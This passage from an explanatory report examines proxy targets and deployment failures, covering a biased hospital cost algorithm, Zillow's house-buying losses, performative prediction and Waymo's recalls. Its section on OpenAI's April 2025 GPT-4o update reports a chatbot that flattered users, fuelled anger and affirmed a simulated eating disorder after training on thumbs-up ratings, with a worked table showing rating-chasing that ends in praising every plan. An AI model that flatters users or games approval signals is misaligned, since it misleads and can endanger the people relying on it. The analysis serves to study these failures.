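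The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. When the label combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the inputs or the training method.

The study did not name the product, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum. The article also reported that New York regulators had told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was correct, but hospitals were using the score to decide who needed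 help.

UnitedHealth also said, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, that the score was "just one of many data elements". Doctors at the hospital did have other information, but it corrected little of the bias, if any. In the study, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%.

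### Better cost models

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) draws on work with dozens of health-care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. In that work, the team found that bias came far more often from choosing the wrong target than from predicting the right target poorly for some groups. This is one team's experience, not a survey, but there is good reason to expect such errors to last, because the usual accuracy check compares predictions with the proxy, and a model that predicts the proxy well passes. The Society of Actuaries, for example, had judged ten of the most widely used health-risk algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

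*A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* describes Franklin, a later model that predicts costs much more accurately than Medicare's existing method. Franklin puts 15.8% of Black and 22.9% of Hispanic patients in the lowest tenth of predicted costs, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under the existing method. Franklin's figures are close to what these patients actually cost. Medicare uses such predictions to set payments, but if a hospital used them to allocate nurses, the more accurate model would push many Black and Hispanic patients further down the list. Cost data alone cannot show whether these patients also need less care.

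A tool can also predict its own proxy inaccurately. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* covers 2.6 million people in six states who were on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. A standard tool underestimated the costs of Black patients and overestimated those of white patients, with errors of $11 to $46 a month. The best new model reduced the errors to between $5 and $25. An ordinary accuracy check, broken down by race, can find this kind of error because it is an error about cost, but it would not have found the bias in Impact Pro.

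### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The gap between cost and need in the hospital existed before anyone wrote the software, but training can widen this kind of gap in a chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

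OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes also prefer an answer because it agrees with them.

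The updated model praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy, an example of Goodhart's law in conversation, as seeking human approval through answers that look better to raters but aren't.

It is uncertain how much of this came from the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Neither account reports a version trained without the thumbs signal, so the signal's role is the company's inference.

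Before the release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on prepared sets of questions, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and usage. But OpenAI had also trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, so the trial relied partly on the same flawed measure whose effects it needed to detect.

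Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its release process did not test for sycophancy. In Bajaj's terms, this was incidental blindness. OpenAI trusted the good numbers over the testers' vague unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

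The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and got them. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

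OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, be willing to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and give more weight to its expert testers. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback, and in its first account it promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI made these promises within about a week of the withdrawal, so neither account could include evidence that they worked.

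### A proxy that rises while the goal falls

A useful rating can become a harmful target. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 users each describe a business plan to a chatbot, which either praises or criticises it. The chatbot correctly judges 90% of each kind of plan, with 700 sound and 300 flawed. Users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the praise for sound plans and 70% of the praise for flawed ones, but to only 20% of the criticism of sound plans and 40% of the criticism of flawed ones. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn more thumbs-up, and it ends up praising every plan.

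| | Answers before | Thumbs-up before | Answers after | Thumbs-up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan, praised | 630 | 504 | 700 | 560 |
| Sound plan, criticised | 70 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed plan, criticised | 270 | 108 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed plan, praised | 30 | 21 | 300 | 210 |
| All answers | 1,000 | 647 | 1,000 | 770 |

The share of answers with a thumbs-up rises from 65% to 77%, while the share of correct answers falls from 90% to 70%. The developer had evidence that ratings tracked correctness, because before the training 68% of correct answers earned a thumbs-up, compared with 35% of wrong ones. But that relationship depended on the chatbot usually criticising bad plans, and the training removed the criticism. A user trial that counted thumbs-up would appear successful, but someone who understands business plans could detect the drop in correct answers by reading 100 random conversations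 from each version.

### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy does not have to be perfect. Write it as

Y′ = Y + e,

where Y is the true target and e is the error. If e averages zero and is independent of the information X that the model has about a case, then E[Y′ | X] = E[Y | X], so the best prediction of the proxy is also the best prediction of the true target. Random typing mistakes in a hospital's bills would make a model harder to train but would not turn it against any group. Unequal access to care is different, because it lowers the costs of some patients year after year, and a model can learn that pattern from their past spending even if nobody tells it their race.

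When the error is systematic, more information can make matters worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove this for a model that learns to predict Y′ and then receives an extra input Z. Its mean squared error on the true target changes by

E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)],

where Ŷ is the prediction that uses both X and Z. The first two terms together give the improvement in predicting the proxy, which is never negative. The new input therefore reduces the error on the true target only if the last term outweighs that improvement, which requires Ŷ to rise and fall with Y strongly enough among cases with the same X.

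The main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. If the area has little effect on how people behave, the person there has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that uses the address will correctly predict more future arrests for that person, but it would be wrong to infer more future crime.

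Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also trained two models to predict medical costs from a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. One used 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size tested, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. Removing inputs can therefore help a developer who has only the proxy, but the developer needs to know how the proxy came about to choose which ones to remove.

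These results concern prediction. When a developer instead trains a system to raise a proxy, the system must also be unable to influence e. Training software to predict a patient's future bills does not raise those bills, whereas a chatbot's answer directly affects the rating it receives. A rating can therefore be good enough to compare two existing chatbots but unsafe as a training target.

An operator can expose the gap only with a second measurement that does not share the proxy's error. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* recommends that a person first state what an ideal algorithm would predict, because no automatic check can determine that. The operator can then see whether people with equal scores differ on the second measurement, as in the comparison of Black and white patients' illnesses. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true label for only a subset of cases, and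 *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of three labels.

The second measurement, a count of chronic conditions, may also be a proxy. Doctors can only record conditions in patients they see, so the count may understate illness among people with poor access to care. If it does, the true gap at the hospital was wider than the study found. Illness also does not measure how much a patient would gain from a dedicated nurse. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients gain most. Testing that would require randomly choosing which of several similar patients to enroll, then comparing their outcomes with those of the patients not enrolled.

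## People and markets that react to the model

Many predictions change what they describe because people respond to them. A homeowner who gets an automated offer sells only if the price suits her, and a doctor who gets a warning treats the patient. A model's past accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its future accuracy, even if the operator stays in the same place and serves the same population.

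### Zillow's house-buying business

Zillow, a US property website, has published automated estimates of house prices, called Zestimates, since 2006. In 2018 it also began to buy houses, starting with pilots in Phoenix and Las Vegas (Fortune, 2022). The service, Zillow Offers, made owners quick offers, then repaired and resold the houses it bought. The property industry calls such companies iBuyers.

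Investors alleged that Zillow originally based its offers on an algorithm and the judgement of pricing analysts (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion*, 2024). In February 2021 it announced a programme in which algorithms would produce the initial offer (Law Street Media, *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*).

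Zillow had to predict what a house would sell for three to six months later, after repairs. It told shareholders in a letter, quoted by WRAL TechWire, that it had wanted to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". It aimed to keep its average return per house within 2% of breaking even.

Zillow's annual report for 2021, *Form 10-K*, gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for houses on the market and 7.26% for houses that are not. Zillow resold houses for $387,600 on average that year, so a 7.26% error would be about $28,000. Zillow did not necessarily offer the Zestimate as its price, so these figures only indicate how hard it was to price houses accurately.

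The business's purchases grew about twelvefold in a year. The 2020 figures below come from Zillow's shareholder letter for that quarter. Michigan Public (2021) reported the later house counts, and the other figures are in Zillow's closure announcement (2021).

| | July–September 2020 | July–September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Houses bought | 808 | 9,680 |
| Houses sold | 583 | 3,032 |
| Revenue of the Homes division | $187 million | $1,186 million |
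| Division's loss before tax | $76 million | $422 million |

The value of the houses and other inventory on Zillow's books rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later, according to Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* (2021).

On 18 October 2021, Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts and blamed a shortage of renovation and operating capacity. On 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also wrote down its houses by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get, and forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses for the last quarter. Resale prices were then higher than it had expected, and in its February 2022 shareholder letter Zillow reported a write-down of $93 million for that quarter and $408 million for the year.

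The average return per house, before interest, fell from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to a loss of 6.19%, or $24,738, in the fourth. The company's revenue rose from $3.3 billion in 2020 to $8.1 billion in 2021, which put it on the Fortune 500 for the first time, but it lost $528 million that year.

### Zero average error and a loss on every purchase

A company that buys houses can lose money even if its pricing model is right on average. Suppose it values many houses, each worth $300,000. Its model prices half of them 5% too high, at $315,000, and half 5% too low, at $285,000. The company offers every owner the model's price. The owners know what their houses are worth and sell only if the offer is at least $300,000. The company therefore buys only the houses it has overvalued and overpays by $15,000 for each.

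Write e for the model's price minus the true value. Then

E[e] = 0, but E[e | the owner sells] = $15,000.

Out of 100 offers, 50 succeed, and the company pays $15.75 million for houses worth $15 million. A test of the model on all 100 houses would find no bias. To detect the overpayment, the company would have to look separately at the houses it bought, and it would learn their true value only on resale.

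Suppose it does this, finds that it pays 5% too much, and scales every offer down to match. It now offers $300,000 to the owners who used to get $315,000, and about $271,000 to the rest. It buys the same half of the houses as before and breaks even. The new model is accurate for every house the company buys, but its average valuation is now almost 5% too low.

Real sellers will accept somewhat less than full value for a fast and certain sale, and an iBuyer makes its money from that difference. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Intermediating Houses So Difficult*, found that iBuyers earned a 5% spread between their buying and selling prices. On a $300,000 house that is $15,000, which the overpayment in the example would wipe out.

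Buchak and colleagues argue that buying quickly leaves the buyer with less information. An algorithm may miss a feature that is obvious to anyone who has lived in the house, and an owner who knows of a defect has more reason to accept the algorithm's price, a problem economists call adverse selection. iBuyers limited it by choosing places where houses sold quickly and automated valuations worked well. Matvos told Vanek Smith and Ma that these were places with standardised housing in a narrow price range.

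A co-author of the study writes for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% of a house's value can attract enough problematic houses to make an iBuyer's market share collapse. That figure comes from an economic model, and its measure of error may differ from Zillow's. Still, the Zestimate's median error of 7.26% for unlisted houses is cause for concern.

### Why Zillow Offers failed

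Zillow's managers mainly blamed their forecasts. On Zillow's earnings call (2021), finance chief Allen Parker said the forecasts had lagged behind the rapid rise in prices early in the year, just when the company decided to buy faster. Price growth then slowed sharply, and Zillow found that it had agreed to pay more for houses than it could expect to get back. This could happen even if house prices kept rising, as long as they rose more slowly than the model assumed.

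The same change affected other iBuyers. Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report* puts the median markup across all iBuyers at 6.7% in the second quarter and 1.8% in the third, and in several cities the typical house sold at a loss. This supports the market explanation, but less strongly than it might seem, because Zillow made more than a third of that quarter's iBuyer purchases.

Adverse selection alone cannot explain the reversal, since owners also knew more about their houses than Zillow did in the second quarter, when Zillow made money on the average sale. But rising prices can hide the losses from adverse selection. If the company in the example holds a house for four months while prices rise 1.5% a month, the house gains about $18,000, which covers the $15,000 overpayment. If prices rise only 0.5% a month, the house gains $6,000 and the company loses $9,000 before costs. The company would appear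 to fail suddenly, although it had been overpaying by the same amount all along.

Some evidence points to selection at Zillow, but none of it is decisive. Only about 10% of serious sellers accepted its offers, so owners may have picked the generous ones, but they may also have refused for other reasons. RealTrends (2021) describes a house in Fountain Hills, Arizona, that had found no buyer in 25 days at $342,000. Zillow bought it for $406,000 and later listed it at $364,000. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America review of more than 300 Zillow houses that found large overpayments in some places. The review covered houses still for sale, however, and Zillow may already have sold its best purchases. Buchak and colleagues proposed their explanation in advance. According to Stanford GSB, the business school where two of them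 work, they used data from 2013 to 2018 and published a first version in December 2020, eleven months before the closure.

Investors who are suing Zillow put more of the blame on its managers. A complaint published by the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check (2026) alleges that managers thought the model was pricing houses too low to meet their purchase targets, so they started a programme called Project Ketchup to buy more. According to a summary by Midpage, a legal research site, the investors allege that human "overlays" raised offers 4 to 8 percentage points above the algorithm's recommendation. At Zillow's average resale price, that would be $15,500 to $31,000 per house. Zillow's fourth-quarter loss of $24,738 per house falls within that range.

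The match in size does not prove the cause, and no court has ruled on whether the allegation is true. Zillow responded that it had disclosed the "inherent pricing risks" of the programme "from day one", according to Law360. A trial is due in September 2027. Bloomberg's *Zillow’s zeal to outbid for homes backfires in flipping fumble* separately supports part of the story. It reports that Zillow adjusted its algorithms to make higher offers and won so many houses that it had to stop bidding.

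Higher offers make selection worse. If the company in the example adds 4% to every price, owners of undervalued houses are offered about $296,000 and still refuse. Owners of overvalued houses accept $327,600, which raises the overpayment from $15,000 to $27,600. Managers would quickly notice if offers were too low, because purchases would fall short of the target. When offers are too high, purchases increase, so the buying appears successful until the company puts the houses back on sale.

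Limited renovation capacity probably mattered less to the price Zillow paid, but it added to the risk. Zillow bought about three houses for every one it sold in the third quarter, and Parker admitted that the company had overestimated how quickly it could expand. Each month a house waited for repairs added holding costs and pushed its resale further beyond the forecast.

The most plausible explanation combines these causes. Zillow raised its bids in a rising market, owners accepted the offers that suited them, and price growth slowed while thousands of houses waited for repairs. The published accounts do not separate the losses from each cause. If investors are right about the overlays, the algorithm recommended lower prices than Zillow paid, so the case is weaker evidence against the algorithm than people often assume.

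Rich Barton, the chief executive, said on the call that Zillow could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets and its operating problems. But he said the business needed to be much larger to offer competitive prices consistently, and at ten or twenty times its size, a similar forecasting error could have endangered the whole company.

### When the data depend on the model

The house buyer's later data depended on its own offers. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, gives a general theory of such cases. In ordinary machine learning, a developer chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average loss on data from a fixed distribution D. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about a case z. In performative prediction, the distribution is D(θ), the data that arise once the model θ is in use. The developer then wants a low performative risk,

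PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A change in θ now has two effects, since it alters both the predictions and the cases on which they are tested.

One special case is strategic classification, in which people change what the model sees to get a better decision. Suppose a dishonest garage discovers that the invented insurer pays bills under €900 on the same day, so it splits a €1,600 bill into two. The amount of a bill then becomes a worse sign of fraud because the model relied on it. Similarly, a borrower might pay off a credit card just before applying for a loan, which could make her a safer borrower or only change her score. A lender also has the problem of selective labels, because it sees repayments only from the people it lends to. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines the two problems.

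Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining. If the current model is θₜ, the next is

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces. A model is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is judged on the data it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues point out that neither property implies the other. Retraining searches only for a stable model, because it doesn't account for how the world would have responded to a different one.

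Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) sets out. The loss must be strongly convex, with a constant γ, so that it curves upwards at least that much around its minimum. It must also be smooth, with a constant β that limits how fast its slope changes as the model or the data change. Finally, the data must not respond too strongly to the model:

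W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖, with ε < γ/β.

W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. ε is the largest shift in the data per unit of change in the model. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

### Warnings that prevent the outcome

In medicine, a useful warning can spoil the data for the next model. Imagine a group of similar patients, 40% of whom fall seriously ill without extra treatment. A hospital installs a model that correctly predicts this risk. Staff respond in proportion to the score, and their treatment works, so the share who fall ill becomes

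p(θ) = 0.40 − 0.5θ,

where θ is the predicted risk. At a prediction of 40%, only 20% fall ill. The hospital then retrains the model on the new records, and the model learns that these patients have a 20% risk. Staff relax, and more patients fall ill.

| Version of the model | Predicted risk | Patients who then fall ill |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 20% |
| Second | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 25% |
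| Fourth | 25% | 27.5% |
| Stable | 26.7% | 26.7% |

Retraining converges here because the outcome responds moderately to the prediction. A change of one percentage point in the prediction changes the outcome by half a point, so ε is 0.5. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so the condition for convergence is ε < 1.

The stable model's predictions match the results exactly, but more patients fall ill under it than under the first model. It isn't optimal either. The average squared error is

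PR(θ) = p(θ)(1 − θ)² + (1 − p(θ))θ² = 0.4 − 1.3θ + 2θ²,

which is lowest at θ = 0.325. That model overstates the risk, since only 23.75% of patients fall ill, yet its error is 0.189, compared with 0.196 for the stable model. It prompts more treatment, which makes illness rarer and easier to predict. The first model has the largest error of the three, 0.200, and the fewest sick patients. So a hospital that chose between them on accuracy alone would reject the one that had helped its patients most.

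Hospital alerts usually have a threshold, which can prevent retraining from ever producing a stable model. Suppose 40% of a group will fall ill without treatment and 10% with it, and staff treat everyone in the group only if the predicted risk is 30% or more. A model that predicts 40% triggers treatment, so the next version predicts 10%. That version triggers no treatment, illness returns to 40%, and the cycle repeats. No stable model exists because every prediction leads staff to a decision that makes it wrong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) discusses this kind of instability, which can arise when a small change in the model causes an abrupt change in the data.

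Even a hospital that never retrains its model can misread its records. Among 1,000 of these patients, the first model's warnings prevent 200 of the 400 expected illnesses. An audit would find 200 sick patients among the 1,000 flagged and report a positive predictive value of 20%, half of what the developer had measured. It would count the 200 patients who stayed well because of the warnings as false alarms.

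These numbers are invented, and the effect at a real hospital depends on how staff respond and how well the treatment works. A warning that arrives after the doctor has acted, as the Epic Sepsis Model's often did in Houston, prevents little, so it distorts later records less. Medical models still need updates, and *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, lists changes in how clinicians and patients behave among the reasons. An update trained on ordinary records will reflect both those changes and the effects of earlier warnings.

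Recording each warning and the treatment that followed helps, but it doesn't show what would have happened without them. Doctors also treat the patients who worry them most, so treated and untreated patients differ in ways the records may miss. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial such as MetroHealth's, in which some patients received usual care without the warnings, so their records show the risk without the model's influence. But once a trial has found that the warnings help, it is hard to justify withholding them from more patients just to collect training data that the model hasn't affected.

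## Rare situations met after expansion

A system can also fail in a situation too rare to have come up in testing. Like the invented insurer, a taxi company meets such situations more often as it grows. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, operated in ten or more US cities by the spring of 2026. Its recalls are documented in detail because US law requires a manufacturer to send the regulator a dated account of each one.

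### What a pilot can rule out

Developers of driverless cars call a system's approved operating conditions its operational design domain (ODD). *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines the ODD as the conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These can include the area, the weather, the time of day and the type of road. But a domain has only the limits that somebody thought to set. One that includes Austin's streets on a dry school morning also includes everything that can happen there, whether or not the system has been tested on it.

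Before opening a service, a company usually runs a pilot, a trial with few cars. Suppose that a certain dangerous event happens once in 10 million miles on average, and that each event is independent of the others. The probability of meeting none in n miles is

P(0) = e^(−λn),

where λ is the rate per mile. For a pilot of 3 million miles, λn is 0.3 and the probability is 74%. About three such pilots in four would therefore end without a single event. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, would meet one about every five weeks.

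A clean pilot still puts an upper limit on the event's rate, λ. The chance of driving n miles without the event is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn ≈ 3, so one can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3 million clean miles, the rate could still be as high as one per million miles, ten times the true rate in the example. To show that the event is rarer than once in 10 million miles, the company would need 30 million clean miles, which is ten such pilots or 15 weeks of the fleet's driving.

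The rule assumes a constant rate and independent events, and a driverless fleet can violate both assumptions. A new software release can raise the rate overnight, so incident-free miles on the old release are weak evidence about the new one. Miles in dry weather are no evidence about floods. Since the cars share their software, a situation that causes one to fail may cause several to fail on the same day.

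### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. Waymo's software was supposed to do this, but it also had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall report to the regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With that release, the software sometimes calculated that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on while the stop arm was still out.

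Most of the fleet was running the release by mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case, a car that slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a school bus and drove around the front of it, near children getting off. It is unclear from the documents whether these were the same event. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta car from the media and opened an inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October. NHTSA thought earlier cases were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were covering so many miles.

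Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December it declared a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

The failure was rare even though school buses are common. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. Over seven weeks, police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault. Even assuming only 2,000 encounters a week, that is fewer than one citation per 1,000 encounters. At that rate, a test with 100 staged encounters would show no violation about 92% of the time. Some violations led to no citation, so the true rate was higher, but a modest test could still have missed the fault.

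The Austin school district had unusually good evidence because its buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. The Robot Report describes a letter on NHTSA's website in which the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were carrying pupils. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo refused and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of these came before August, the August release did not cause them.

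On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents, describes the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car stopped correctly and sent a question to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker in Michigan who advises cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November correction dealt with the software's mistaken reason for moving on, so it did not protect against a person's wrong answer.

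Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo maintains that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. In a statement to CBS News, reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company said Austin had once recorded more than 10,000 human violations a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses each group encountered, which is one of the figures NHTSA requested from Waymo.

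The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) points out that the agency can recommend changes but not enforce them. CBS News reported that the work could take 12 to 14 months, until early 2027. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator said most incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

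### Flooded roads

Waymo began operating in a 60-square-mile area of San Antonio in February 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). The first of two flood incidents there came on 4 April, when an empty car got stuck in high water, as WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports. On 20 April the city's airport recorded 4.42 inches of rain, making it the third-wettest April day on record there, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Another empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The flood swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later.

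Waymo's recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles and dates the affected systems from March 2022, so the fault may have been on the road for four years before a deep enough flood on a higher-speed road exposed it. The report's chronology starts with the 20 April incident. It does not mention the 4 April incident, which may have involved a different problem, since the recall concerns only higher-speed roads.

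Stopping for water on the road can block traffic, so slowing down without stopping is less careless than it sounds. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) speculates that Waymo had overcorrected an earlier habit, in which cars halted in traffic because of small puddles. Choosing when a car should stop is like setting the threshold for a hospital alert. Cars that stop less readily will block the road less often but will sometimes enter a flood.

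As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could operate. On the day of the accident, it began using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on fast roads. It had not finished a permanent remedy by May, when NHTSA (2026) wrote to require an amended report describing one.

About a month after the San Antonio accident, Waymo cars got stuck in floods in Atlanta. One passenger, a journalist, told the AJC that her car had stopped in water three times (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). The last time, under a bridge, it had taken the lane with more water while other cars moved freely in the next lane. Waymo said that the storm had flooded the streets before the weather service issued an alert, and that such alerts were only one of its inputs. Still, weather limits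 can keep a car out of a flood only if somebody predicts the flood in time. Otherwise the car has to recognise the danger when it arrives, and Waymo had not yet finished that part of the remedy.

Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in six cities after that week's storms. Waymo also paused service in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that stopped at flooded junctions and blocked other traffic, and it was unclear whether they were unable to continue or were avoiding the water.

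### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a sign for a closed ramp and into planned roadworks on a freeway. Five cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo blames software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both.

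Seven events in one day would be very unlikely if they were independent and occurred at a low rate. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but they differ in their habits and in what they notice, whereas these cars all made the same mistake.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It updated the software between 16 and 29 June, and the recall covered 3,871 vehicles. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, but the problem came back. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three cars had entered closed roadworks in Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide.

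On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which it was still developing a remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's hand signals but then lost sight of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November.

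### A city without traffic lights

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets and blocked other vehicles. According to SFist, Waymo said the cars had all sent requests at once for its staff to confirm how to cross the dark junctions, and the staff could not keep up.

A remote-assistance team that copes easily on ordinary days can fail this way. Suppose 800 cars each send one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. This is 400 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy about seven people. If a power cut makes each car send a question every two minutes, the same fleet needs 200 people. A pilot with 20 cars would have needed only five people during a power cut, so it might not have exposed the shortage even if one had occurred.

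### How quickly Waymo reacted

| | School buses | Flooded fast roads | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event in Waymo's recall report | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| First restriction on driving | None reported | Same day | After review began on 20 April |
| Time until the software update began | 44 days | No final remedy by May 2026 | 66 days |
| Time until the whole fleet had it | 56 days | – | 79 days |
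| Similar events afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Waymo spent most of this time finding and testing a correction. Installation took 12 days for the school-bus update and 13 for the freeway update. Waymo owns every car in its fleet, so unlike a carmaker that has sold its vehicles, it doesn't have to persuade thousands of owners to accept a repair.

Some of these failures were easier to notice than others. A car in a creek or a line of stalled taxis is obvious, but when a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, even its passengers may not know that it broke the law. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case within days of the release reaching most of the fleet. Cameras on Austin's school buses gave the district its own count of violations, which it could use to dispute Waymo's claim that the problem was solved.

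### Fewer crashes on average

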